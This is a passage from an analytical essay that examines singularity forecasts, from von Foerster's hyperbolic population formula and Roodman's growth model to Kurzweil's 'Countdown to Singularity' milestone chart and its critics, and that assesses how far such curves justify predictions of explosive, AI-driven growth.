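| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* reports that the historian Alan MacEachern found von Foerster's formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts. This was probably because death rates in poor countries fell faster than demographers expected while birth rates stayed high. The formula didn't use birth or death rates, so errors in forecasting them didn't affect it. It assumed that growth would keep speeding up, which it did for a few years.

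The growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the early 1960s. Under the formula, it should have reached 1.9% by 1975 and 2.7% by 1990, so actual growth was too slow from about the mid-1970s. The population was by then ahead of the formula's prediction, and it took until about 1993 for the formula to catch up. Sources disagree about the halfway point, late in 1993. Willms puts the population slightly ahead, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that it began to fall behind around then. The formula and current estimates both give about 5.6 billion for that date, so the population was just crossing the formula's curve.

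The date passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. Growth had departed from the old pattern thirty years earlier, so this was no surprise, and it refutes only the assumption that the pattern would continue. Von Foerster may not have held that assumption himself. Time reported in 1960 that he didn't believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to get attention. He wanted governments to cut the birth rate by about half, for example by taxing large families. The birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level, mostly because families chose to have fewer children.

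The failure shows that growing precision is not enough reason to trust a forecast. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used their method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimates became more precise because they used more data about the past, but that data could not show that the pattern would last. The formula also fails when run backwards, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

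Yakovenko fitted newer data and found that the population followed a hyperbola only from about 1700 to 2000, with the infinity in 2030. He then replaced the infinity with a peak, using the formula

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where t is the year and C is a constant. Far from 2030 this is almost the same as the hyperbola, but it never exceeds 8.23 billion. The population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and has been growing by about 70 million a year, so it has probably passed that peak already. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). Yakovenko's curve describes how the population left the hyperbola, but it contains nothing about births or deaths that would tell us what happens next.

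### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the hyperbola in 1993. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of most goods. If each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them. Better technology produces more food, which supports more people.

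A few lines of algebra turn this into von Foerster's curve. Let P be the population and A the level of technology, and let output be A·P^a, where a is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Kremer assumed that the population always grows until each person has just enough to live on. If that amount is c, then A·P^a = c·P, so

P = (A/c)^(1/(1 − a)).

If every person adds to technology equally, the growth rate of A is g·P, where g is a constant. By the equation above, the population grows 1/(1 − a) times as fast as technology, which gives

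growth rate of P = g·P / (1 − a).

Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate. This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, where B again measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. Kremer estimated B at 1.22 (standard error 0.11) from population figures for the million years up to 1960. Including later years lowered the estimate to 1.03.

Kremer also found some evidence that didn't depend on the shape of a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger populations should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the connected land mass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order of size. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the people had died out. This is what the theory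 predicts, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's loop requires extra output to lead to extra people. Falling birth rates broke that link, in the richest countries from about 1880 and elsewhere later. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, explains that most of the earlier growth came from more children surviving, and that little was left to gain once child mortality was low. He adds that people almost everywhere now want about two children. He still thinks the old curve may reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge.

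A small extension of the model shows why growth stopped speeding up. Some inputs to production increase when people invest more output in them. Call their combined weight κ. Over the long run these inputs grow roughly in step with output, which makes output proportional to A^(1/(1 − κ)). If a fixed share of output pays for research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the section on diminishing returns, then technology's growth rate is proportional to

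A^(1/(1 − κ) − β).

It rises as technology improves if β is below 1/(1 − κ). Roodman's illustrative weights are 0.3 each for capital, people and skills, and 0.1 for natural resources. The table applies them to four situations.

| Inputs that grow with output | κ | Growth speeds up if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, people and skills (before birth rates fell) | 0.9 | 10 |
| Capital and skills | 0.6 | 2.5 |
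| Capital only | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Capital and machines that replace people and their skills | 0.9 | 10 |

Roodman recalculated Bloom and colleagues' β for the American economy to fit a model of this kind and got 4.0. With that value, growth speeds up in the first and last situations but not in the other two. So the same theory can explain why growth accelerated for thousands of years, why the acceleration ended when birth rates fell, and why it might start again with machine workers, which an economy can also build much faster than it can raise children.

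Diminishing returns to research seemed to rule out accelerating growth in the economy as a whole when we assumed that research effort only doubled whenever technology did. Here the other inputs grow too, so output grows much faster than technology, and research gets a share of that output.

But this conclusion depends on the weights. With β at 4.0, growth stops speeding up once the inputs that can't grow with output have a combined weight of 0.25 or more. Natural resources already account for 0.1, so if jobs that only people can do accounted for another 0.15, machine workers would not restore the loop.

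### Roodman's model

Roodman wanted to know what the long-run record implies if we treat it with proper statistics. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

where y is gross world product, s and B have the same meaning as in the hyperbolic formula, and δ is a steady loss or gain that doesn't depend on the size of the economy. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a curve and measured how far the data lay from it. Roodman's shocks instead become part of history. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, everything that depends on the wheel comes later too. He wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it to a preprint server in May 2026, with data that end in 2019.

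For population before 1900 he mostly used the McEvedy and Jones atlas. For income per person he used the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, which start in AD 1, and assumed $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier. To fill gaps, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in his series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe by making workers scarce.

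Roodman prefers the version that starts in 10,000 BC and uses one figure per decade after 1950. It puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and gives 2047 as the median year in which the economy becomes infinite, with a standard error of eight years. The other versions give similar results:

| Data | B | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, every decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 1 million BC, every decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
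| From 1 million BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 10,000 BC, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| The same period, using De Long's figures | 0.52 | 2022 |

The last version has already failed. In the fourth, adding the years from 2000 to 2019 made the date 16 years later. Estimates of von Foerster's date would have become more precise in the centuries after Charlemagne, but Roodman's date has been moving later almost as fast as time passes.

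We can see why from the rule that a hyperbola's growth rate is 1/(B·w), where w is the time left. If the economy were to become infinite in 2047, it should have been growing by about 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5%, a year in 2019. Between 2000 and 2019 it grew by 3.7% a year. (This ignores the shocks and δ, which make only a modest difference.)

In the model, the chance that the economy never becomes infinite is about 10⁻⁶⁹. That figure assumes the equation is correct and will stay correct, so it is almost no guide to the real probability. Fitted to data from 1 million BC, the same model implies that our ancestors had a 97.8% chance of never achieving lasting growth. Either we were very lucky or, as Roodman admits, the model leaves out something important. He suspects that the invention of language changed how growth worked.

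Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation has been applied beyond the conditions it can describe, rather than as a forecast, and he lists what it omits. Investment and invention happen in steps that take time, which matters little when the economy grows by 1% a year but a great deal when it grows by 1% an hour. People would also change how much they save and invest as growth accelerated. Production also uses up natural resources and is limited by the energy reaching the Earth's surface.

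He simulated an economy in which production erodes its resources. Output rose towards infinity, as before, and then fell to zero as the resources ran out. He concludes that the long-run record is evidence of instability, which could mean a boom driven by AI or a collapse. That conclusion seems to summarize his results more fairly than the date does. A model in which every input feeds back into every other does not naturally settle into a stable state, so something outside those feedbacks must produce the steady growth that most forecasters assume.

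### Smooth curve or separate steps?

Garfinkel's doubts about ancient population figures, described earlier, apply to the hyperbola as much as to Hanson's growth modes. If he is right, we can't tell from the data whether growth was speeding up all along. The growth rate might have risen only once, during the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel's best guess is that growth before then was irregular, with some upper limit on its rate.

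Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against the claim that B is 1, and that an economy heads for infinity with any B above zero. He had also tested how errors in the data affect the result. When he cut the oldest figures by almost two thirds, and later figures by less, B fell to 0.49 and the median year became 2050. When he multiplied the oldest figures by 2.7 instead, B was 0.62 and the year was 2043. The result therefore changes little if historians' guesses are all too high or all too low. But the test can't detect long periods of stagnation between two guesses, which Garfinkel suspects occurred.

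The two sides also judge a good fit differently. Hanson's model with gradual transitions had a much smaller average error than the best hyperbola (1.7% against 10%), but it had more adjustable numbers. His comparison also requires history to stay close to one fixed curve. If shocks have lasting effects, as in Roodman's model, the economy can stay far from the curve for centuries even though the equation is right. Roodman pointed out that a model without a stated rule for its errors can never fail, because any mismatch can be attributed to chance.

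The smooth curve has problems on his own stricter test. Output was increasingly far above the model's predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been increasingly far below them since 1960. Independent random shocks shouldn't produce runs like these. Something seems to have pushed growth up during the Industrial Revolution and held it down later, which is closer to Hanson's picture.

Yakovenko's results support the same conclusion. Before about 1693 the population followed a much slower curve, which would have reached infinity only in the year 3130. It then switched to the faster one, and the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. He attributes the switch to industry and fossil fuels. But his early figures come from a database that fills the gaps between a few old estimates, which is why Roodman avoided it.

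Smooth growth can also look like a series of steps. Christiano suggested that a small group can grow much faster than the rest of the world for a long time without noticeably affecting total growth. Once the group makes up a large share of the world economy, total growth seems to jump. British industry might have done this in the eighteenth century, and an automated part of the economy could do it again.

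If growth followed a smooth hyperbola, it should already be faster than it is, and each decade of ordinary growth counts against that model. If growth comes in steps, a century of slow growth is unsurprising, but another step isn't guaranteed. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more.

### A century and a half of steady growth

The best economic data we have show no acceleration. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years and is now roughly 20 times as large. Under Roodman's equation, an economy that has grown 20-fold should be growing about five times as fast as it did at the start. The United States is a better test than the world as a whole, because poorer countries can grow quickly for a while by copying others' technology.

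Steady growth is hard to explain because most models produce it only if one parameter has exactly the right value. With any other value, growth either explodes or dies away. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson favours the explanation that ideas get harder to find but the number of researchers has grown fast enough to compensate. That would make steady growth temporary. If the number of researchers stops rising as population growth slows, income growth should slow too.

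In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that growth was about to accelerate. He reasoned that if computers and other capital can easily replace workers, signs such as a rising share of income going to capital and faster productivity growth should appear in advance. Most of the signs he looked for were missing. A few, including capital's share, were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that the singularity would be about a century away or more.

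The approach to an economic singularity could be slow. Let σ now measure how easily capital and labour replace each other. If σ is 1.25 and capital grows 10% a year faster than labour, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows by (1 − 1/1.25) × 10%, or 2%, a year. Capital's share would then take about a century to rise from a third to 80%. This assumes that σ and the growth of capital stay the same. A machine that could suddenly do many more jobs would raise σ, and Nordhaus's data ended before language models could do useful work. His tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way at the time, but weaker evidence about the next few decades.

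### Does productivity grow by addition?

Growth may not even be exponential. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, grows by a constant percentage each year. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that it grows by a fixed amount instead.

If American productivity in 1947 counts as 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at first. After 40 years productivity had doubled, so the same 0.025 was only 1.25%, and after 60 years it was 1%. In the growth equation, this means B is −1. On this account, the slowdown in productivity growth that has long puzzled economists reflects the same yearly gain on a larger base, not a change in the underlying trend.

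Jones and colleagues compared the two models by having each forecast American productivity ten years ahead, starting around 1900 and using only the data available at each date. The results were inconclusive until about 1960. After that the additive model forecast better, and by 2022 the evidence favoured it almost completely. It also did better in most of a group of 23 countries, where the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger. Even Taiwan's rapid growth was additive. Professional forecasters seem to have noticed this pattern, since their predictions have been closer to linear than exponential.

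This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks hyperbolic growth continued quietly through the twentieth century, but less of one for the idea that growth comes in steps. The yearly gain in American productivity more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950, and Jones and colleagues note that such gains also rose during industrial revolutions. Neither of their models could forecast the change of the 1930s. So productivity might grow along a straight line for a long time and then switch to a steeper one. Jones and colleagues also compared only two shapes of growth, and accept that their data can't rule out a line that curves slightly upwards.

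### Can anyone rule out explosive growth?

Davidson asked whether gross world product could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. He concluded that this is plausible but far from certain.

His main argument is that machines could restore Kremer's loop. More ideas would lead to more output, more output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would have more ideas. He found that many models built to explain the steady growth of recent decades also predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers well enough. That prediction depends on how completely machines can replace people, rather than on doubtful population figures from thousands of years ago.

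Davidson also makes an argument from ignorance. The growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If we don't understand why, we shouldn't be confident that it can't rise to 30%. This is a reason not to dismiss explosive growth, but it can't make it likely, because the same ignorance leaves room for stagnation. He would rely mainly on the recent record to forecast the near future, and give the longer record more weight for more distant dates.

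Economists who have made forecasts for this century are much more confident. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, the average prediction for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every expert gave at least a 90% chance that it would average less than 5%. But in the survey they saw growth rates only for the twentieth century and answered no questions about explosive growth or advanced AI. They also rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Growth could average less than 5% and still explode late in the century, though the shape of their answers suggests that few expected this.

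Javier Birchenall, an economist who wrote about von Foerster's date in *Science*, thinks von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he mistook a temporary pattern for a permanent law, the Tiroler Tageszeitung reports. Birchenall applies the same warning to current fears that falling birth rates will empty the planet, and to forecasts about AI, where progress can be rapid without accelerating forever. Davidson could agree, since his case depends on a mechanism, not on extending a curve. If machines never become good enough to replace most workers, the theory he favours predicts that growth will slow as the number of researchers levels off.

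## Do Kurzweil's epochs show evolution speeding up towards a singularity?

Ray Kurzweil makes a broader argument than those based on population and output, which people can at least try to measure. He relies on a list of great events, from the first living things to the World Wide Web. He thinks such events have followed one another ever more quickly for billions of years, and that technology will continue the pattern, leading to a singularity in about 2045.

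### Six epochs and a law

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to what holds the information.

| Epoch | What holds the information |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of connections between neurons |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together |
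| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere, rearranged to compute |

We are now in the fourth epoch, and the singularity begins the fifth. Each epoch supplies the tools for the next. For example, DNA built brains, which built technology with the help of opposable thumbs.

Kurzweil calls the general principle the law of accelerating returns. He wrote in 2001 that evolution uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. His contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) gives computers as an example. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but later computers worked out many details of their successors. Any single technology eventually runs out of room for improvement, but Kurzweil expects another to then replace it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

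This feedback is plausible for technology, and is much the same loop Solomonoff described. But the epochs don't show it from the start. By Kurzweil's own account, atoms began to form a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang, molecules followed a few million years later, and life took billions of years more. So within the first epoch the gaps between major events got longer. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) also describes the universe's development as slowing down for its first few billion years. Any general acceleration began with life at the earliest.

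### Computing is one claim and milestones are another

Kurzweil makes two claims about acceleration that are easy to confuse. The first, described earlier, is that computing power per dollar grows double exponentially, which anyone can check against prices. His reason was that as computers become more useful, people spend more on improving them. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to revenues of over a trillion dollars by 2005.

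The other claim is that the "paradigm-shift rate", the rate at which people replace one fundamental technical approach with another, doubles every decade. He calculated that the whole twentieth century was worth about 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and that the twenty-first would be worth about 20,000. We can get these figures by counting every decade at the pace it ends with:

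10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) ≈ 20 years

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) ≈ 20,000 years.

If the pace rises smoothly within each decade, the totals are about 14 and 15,000. The ratio between the centuries is roughly a thousand either way, so the arithmetic is fine, but a year of progress has no agreed unit. Measuring the paradigm-shift rate requires deciding what counts as a paradigm shift, which Kurzweil tries to do with his chart of milestones.

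### How the countdown chart works

The chart, titled "Countdown to Singularity", plots how long ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and how many years passed before the next event on the vertical axis. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. About two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, and 14 years separate the personal computer from the Web. The events in between include the first mammals, spoken language, agriculture, printing and the Industrial Revolution. All the points lie close to a straight line.

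On a chart like this, a straight line at 45 degrees means that the gap after each event is a fixed fraction of the time between that event and the present. If the fraction is a half, an event a million years ago had a successor 500,000 years later, and an event 100 years ago had one after 50 years. The number of events per year is then

2/w

where w is the time left until the line runs out. This is the hyperbolic curve that von Foerster fitted to population.

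The trend is hyperbolic rather than exponential, so it doesn't fit Kurzweil's paradigm-shift rate, which doubles every decade. If the rate had always doubled every decade, events would have been 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times rarer a thousand years ago than today, and nothing on the list would have had time to happen. On the hyperbola, a doubling that starts 1,000 years before the end takes 500 years, and one that starts 20 years before the end takes ten. Kurzweil's figure could therefore match the hyperbola only briefly.

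### The same line from any date

The main objection to the chart is that uneven memory would produce it even if history had never sped up. Suppose people remember about equally many important events from each tenfold span of the past, as many from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000. If there are n events in each span, spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, the gap after an event T years ago is

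T × (1 − 10^(−1/n)).

If each tenfold span of time contains three events, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the gap between one event and the next is always 54% of T, the time from the earlier event to the year the chart is drawn. Plotting the gap against T on logarithmic axes therefore gives a straight line at 45 degrees, whichever year that is.

| Years before the chart | Gap to the next event | Date if drawn in 2000 | Date if drawn in 1525 |
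|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 536 years | 1000 | 525 |
| 464 | 249 years | 1536 | 1061 |
| 215 | 115 years | 1785 | 1310 |
| 100 | 54 years | 1900 | 1425 |
| 46 | 25 years | 1954 | 1479 |
| 22 | 12 years | 1978 | 1503 |

The two charts would look identical, even though one measures time before 2000 and the other measures time before 1525. The best-known version of Kurzweil's chart also has about three events per span, with 28 milestones between roughly 15 billion years ago and 1995.

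Memory might work like this because records of recent times are better and we distinguish recent events more finely. Kurzweil's list, for example, separates the computer from the personal computer but treats art and early cities as a single event.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made this objection to his own chart. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* lists great developments, each half as far from the year 2040 as the one before. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 2⁹ lifetimes of 80 years before 2040, agriculture came 2⁷ lifetimes before, and personal computers and the Web half a lifetime before. He thought each date was accurate to about 10%, but he told readers to take the list with a grain of salt. He was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the end of the series, so he might have picked out the patterns that suited him.

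Schmidhuber's best argument is about historians in 1525. They could have noted that printing came to Europe in about 1444, that Columbus reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation began some 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, they would total 96 years, so the historians could have predicted that history would converge in 1540. He suggests that societies, like individuals, may give a fixed amount of memory to each period of the past, with each period twice as long as the one after it.

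The biologist PZ Myers objected to the early part of the chart. Kurzweil's milestones include the first mammals, the first primates and the first hominids, which are branching points on the way to us. Myers pointed out that one could choose similar branching points on the way to cows, and that cows would then have kept pace with our ancestors through the first few billion years. This shows that those points reflect how biologists classify our relatives, and not how fast anything was improving. (When Kurzweil answered Myers in 2010, in a reply that Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* reports, the argument was about whether scientists could soon reverse-engineer the brain.)

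Change may still have accelerated, and other evidence, including the growth of the world economy, suggests that it has. But the chart adds nothing to that evidence if it would look the same with or without acceleration.

### Fifteen lists with the same bias

Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had chosen the events himself. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found that the combined events followed the same line.

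Most of this material came from the physicist Theodore Modis, whose *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) had collected thirteen lists containing 302 dates. Only two of the lists answered his question about the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. One was his own, and the other was by the Nobel prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, who left the dates for Modis to fill in. Modis later complained that Kurzweil's fifteen lists were not independent, because one was the average of thirteen others.

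Even fifteen separate lists wouldn't answer Schmidhuber's objection that their compilers were all modern and probably shared the same bias. Agreement between the lists shows that educated people in the late twentieth century remembered similar things.

The way Modis combined the lists makes the problem worse. He sorted the 302 dates into time intervals that grew logarithmically towards the past, chosen so that each contained one cluster of dates. The centres of the clusters became the 28 "canonical milestones" that Kurzweil reprinted. Modis says the data suggested this choice. But with one milestone in each logarithmic interval, the gaps between milestones have to be roughly proportional to how long ago they occurred, so the method itself largely produces a straight line.

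### What happens if you extend the line?

In 2005 the journalist Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present. In *The Singularity*, a post for the *Washington Monthly*, he extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should by then have been coming about a week apart. Drum agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, but he wondered why the singularity wasn't already imminent. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium, an online book in progress, that the apparent singularity comes from the way such graphs are drawn, and that any graph with two logarithmic axes will seem to have one.

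Kurzweil (2006) replies to both in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid", arguing that a trend can be extended only when the time axis is linear. He says the milestone charts are meant only to show that paradigm shifts accelerated in the past. He also denies predicting anything infinite, and compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where forces are finite but it is hard to see what lies beyond.

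Kurzweil is right that nobody should extend a line on a logarithmic time axis. But Drum had extended it only over the previous 30 years, which had already happened, and a pattern that fails for the most recent 30 years is a poor basis for predicting when a singularity will happen. Kurzweil's reply also doesn't answer the memory objection, which is about whether the charts show acceleration in the past.

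Kurzweil has better evidence in another chart, which shows on a linear time axis how long people took to adopt telephones, televisions, mobile phones and other inventions. The Web reached a quarter of the population of rich countries within a decade. Adoption times have a fixed definition, so memory can't distort them in the same way. But they only measure how quickly an invention spreads, which doesn't show that equally important inventions are coming more often. The Web also spread quickly partly because people already had computers and telephone lines.

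### When does the series end?

We can use later data to test whether the acceleration is real or an effect of memory. If history is speeding up towards a particular date, later data should keep giving the same date, but if memory produces the line, the date should keep moving as time passes.

Modis fitted two curves to his milestones. He had defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each adds is proportional to

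1 / (time until the next milestone).

Modis's "complexity" is the inverse of the gap between events, and he had no separate measure of it. In his exponential fit, each gap is about 47% as long as the last. After the Internet milestone of 1995, the next gaps would be 13.4 years, 6.3 years, 3 years and so on, which adds up to infinitely many milestones by about 2020. His logistic, or S-shaped, curve grew fastest around 1990 and put the next milestone 38 years after the Internet, in 2033. The logistic curve fitted better, and Modis concluded that change had already begun to slow.

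In an update written about twenty years after *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis observed that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The version of the argument in which change accelerates without limit clearly failed this test.

Modis's own logistic curve has predicted better than the exponential one, but still poorly. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a shorter list of milestones that starts with fire and includes AI in 2023. That is ten years earlier than the logistic curve predicted and 15 years later than the exponential one did. Modis now expects the next cluster of milestones, perhaps including bioengineering and quantum computing, around 2050. If we read the new fit the way he read the old one, the peak rate of change has also moved, from 1990 to about 2015. It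 moved 25 years later in the space of 24 years, so its date looks more like an effect of when he made the list than a fact about history.

Both fits also depend heavily on the choice of a few recent milestones. On Modis's dates, the gaps before the Internet milestone were 287, 103, 46 and 46 years, and the repeated 46 makes the curve seem to bend. Only one other list, Sagan's, covered the twentieth century, and Modis thought its dates for that century were unreliable. If Modis had counted the first digital computers and the discovery of DNA's structure as separate milestones, the bend might have disappeared.

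### Panov and Korotayev

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list in 2003 without using Kurzweil's. It runs from the origin of life to the information revolution. He plotted the number of events per year instead of the time to the next event, which makes it much easier to see what kind of curve the data follow. The curve for his series reaches infinity in about 2027.

Andrey Korotayev, a historian and social scientist in Moscow, then did the same with Modis's milestones. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that they fit

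y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year and y is the number of milestones per year. That is about one per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829. He was surprised that Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential, when his own chart showed a hyperbola with a true mathematical singularity.

The formula fits almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. But we would expect the same kind of formula if people remembered equally many events from each tenfold span of time. Three events per span would give a constant of 1.9, close to the fitted value of 2.054. The fitted value means that each milestone is about 51% as far from the end date as the one before. It's also easy to get a high R² when the data range over many powers of ten.

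The end date is much less certain than the fit. Moving it from 2000 to 2029 changes the time between it and the invention of agriculture by about 0.3%, and makes no visible difference for anything much older. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the last few milestones, and the choice of those events is the most subjective. Applying the formula one step at a time from the Internet in 1995 puts further milestones in about 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026, whereas Modis has counted one further milestone.

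Korotayev reads the formula's end date as a turning point, after which the pace of change will gradually slow. He compares the curve with von Foerster's hyperbola for population growth, which has a nearly identical end date. Population growth stopped following that hyperbola long before that date, which makes his reading more believable than an infinite number of milestones in 2029. But the same data would also fit a long plateau or a collapse. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* similarly argues that Modis's milestones could be the first half of an S-curve or the run-up to a singularity.

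### Does every exponential become an S-curve?

Modis has another objection, which doesn't depend on milestones. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth never stays exponential. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly until they run short of grass. The standard formula is

X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which growth is halfway there, and a sets how steep the curve is.

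Early on, this S-curve is almost the same as an exponential, so someone looking at the early data can't tell that growth will level off. If p is the share of the ceiling already reached, the exponential is 1/(1 − p) times as high as the S-curve. The difference is 1% when p is 1%, 15% when p is 13%, and 100% when p is 50%.

However, Modis claims the ceiling can't be far away. He reasons that nothing has a serious effect on society until it reaches about 10% of its final size, much as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's height is easy to trample. Since computers already have a serious effect, they should have room to grow only about 7- to 14-fold. His examples are American oil production, world population and Moore's law, each of which he thinks began to matter at 7% to 13% of its ceiling.

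This step doesn't work, because banks and airlines already relied on computers in the mid-1970s, when a chip held at most some tens of thousands of components, and chips now hold more than a million times as many. His examples have also held up badly. He expected Intel's processors to gain less than a factor of eight before Moore's law ended, but Nvidia's largest chips went from about 7 billion transistors in 2012 to 104 billion on each piece of silicon in 2024, nearly 15 times as many. His curve also had American oil output continuing to fall, but fracking has more than doubled it since 2009.

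Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new curve starts as the old one flattens. He also argues that the final limits on computing are so distant that growth will reach them only after the singularity. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves must itself lie on a larger S-curve, which will flatten in turn. That is true if the series has any limit, but it doesn't establish where the limit is. The physical limits described earlier are at least twenty powers of ten above today's chips, so for computing, Kurzweil's argument about limits is stronger. But the new technology that he expected to replace the silicon transistor hasn't arrived.

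The S-curve objection is therefore decisive only against growth that never ends, which Kurzweil doesn't predict.

### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Many people take Kurzweil's dates seriously because he has a reputation for accurate forecasts. In 2010 he judged 86% of his past forecasts correct, but independent estimates are much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, organised two assessments by volunteers, who gave the forecasts for 2009 a much lower mark than Kurzweil had and rated more than half of those for 2019 as plainly false.

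Part of the disagreement is about how to score Kurzweil's predictions. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that by 2009 computers would disappear from view, glasses and contact lenses would project images onto our retinas, these displays would provide full virtual reality, and very fast wireless connections would be available everywhere. Only the last was even partly true in 2009. A generous grader could call the passage a good description of where technology was heading, while a strict one would count three failures. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* criticizes many of his forecasts for having so many loopholes that they are hard to prove wrong.

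His 2005 book has forecasts that are easier to check.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers match the brain's computing power | About 2010 | Happened in 2011, by his estimate of the brain |
| Personal computers match it | About 2020 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Scientists understand in detail how every brain region works | About 2025 | Missed |
| Good software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Partly right, but the software didn't come from studying the brain |
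| Machines make almost any product from cheap raw materials | 2020s | No sign of it |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |

Kurzweil's predictions have been most accurate on computing and least accurate on biology and manufacturing, where progress depends on slow experiments and physical equipment. In a typical exchange from 2003, the biologist James Watson said that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight, and Kurzweil said it would take five to ten. Highly effective weight-loss drugs reached the market in 2021, later than Kurzweil predicted but closer to his estimate than to Watson's, though they work mostly by making people want to eat less.

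In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his two main dates. He expects AI to match people at everything they can do by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. The 2029 date seemed extreme when he chose it around 1999. It is now later than the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, although matching people at everything is a much harder test.

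The second date is more doubtful. Kurzweil derived it from hardware trends, and *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that these have fallen far behind his forecast, even by his own data. Merging with machines would also require devices that connect safely to a large part of the brain, and these would have to go through years of human trials. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for an unusually good long-range forecast. That would support his view of computing but not his milestone chart, which he didn't use to work out either date.
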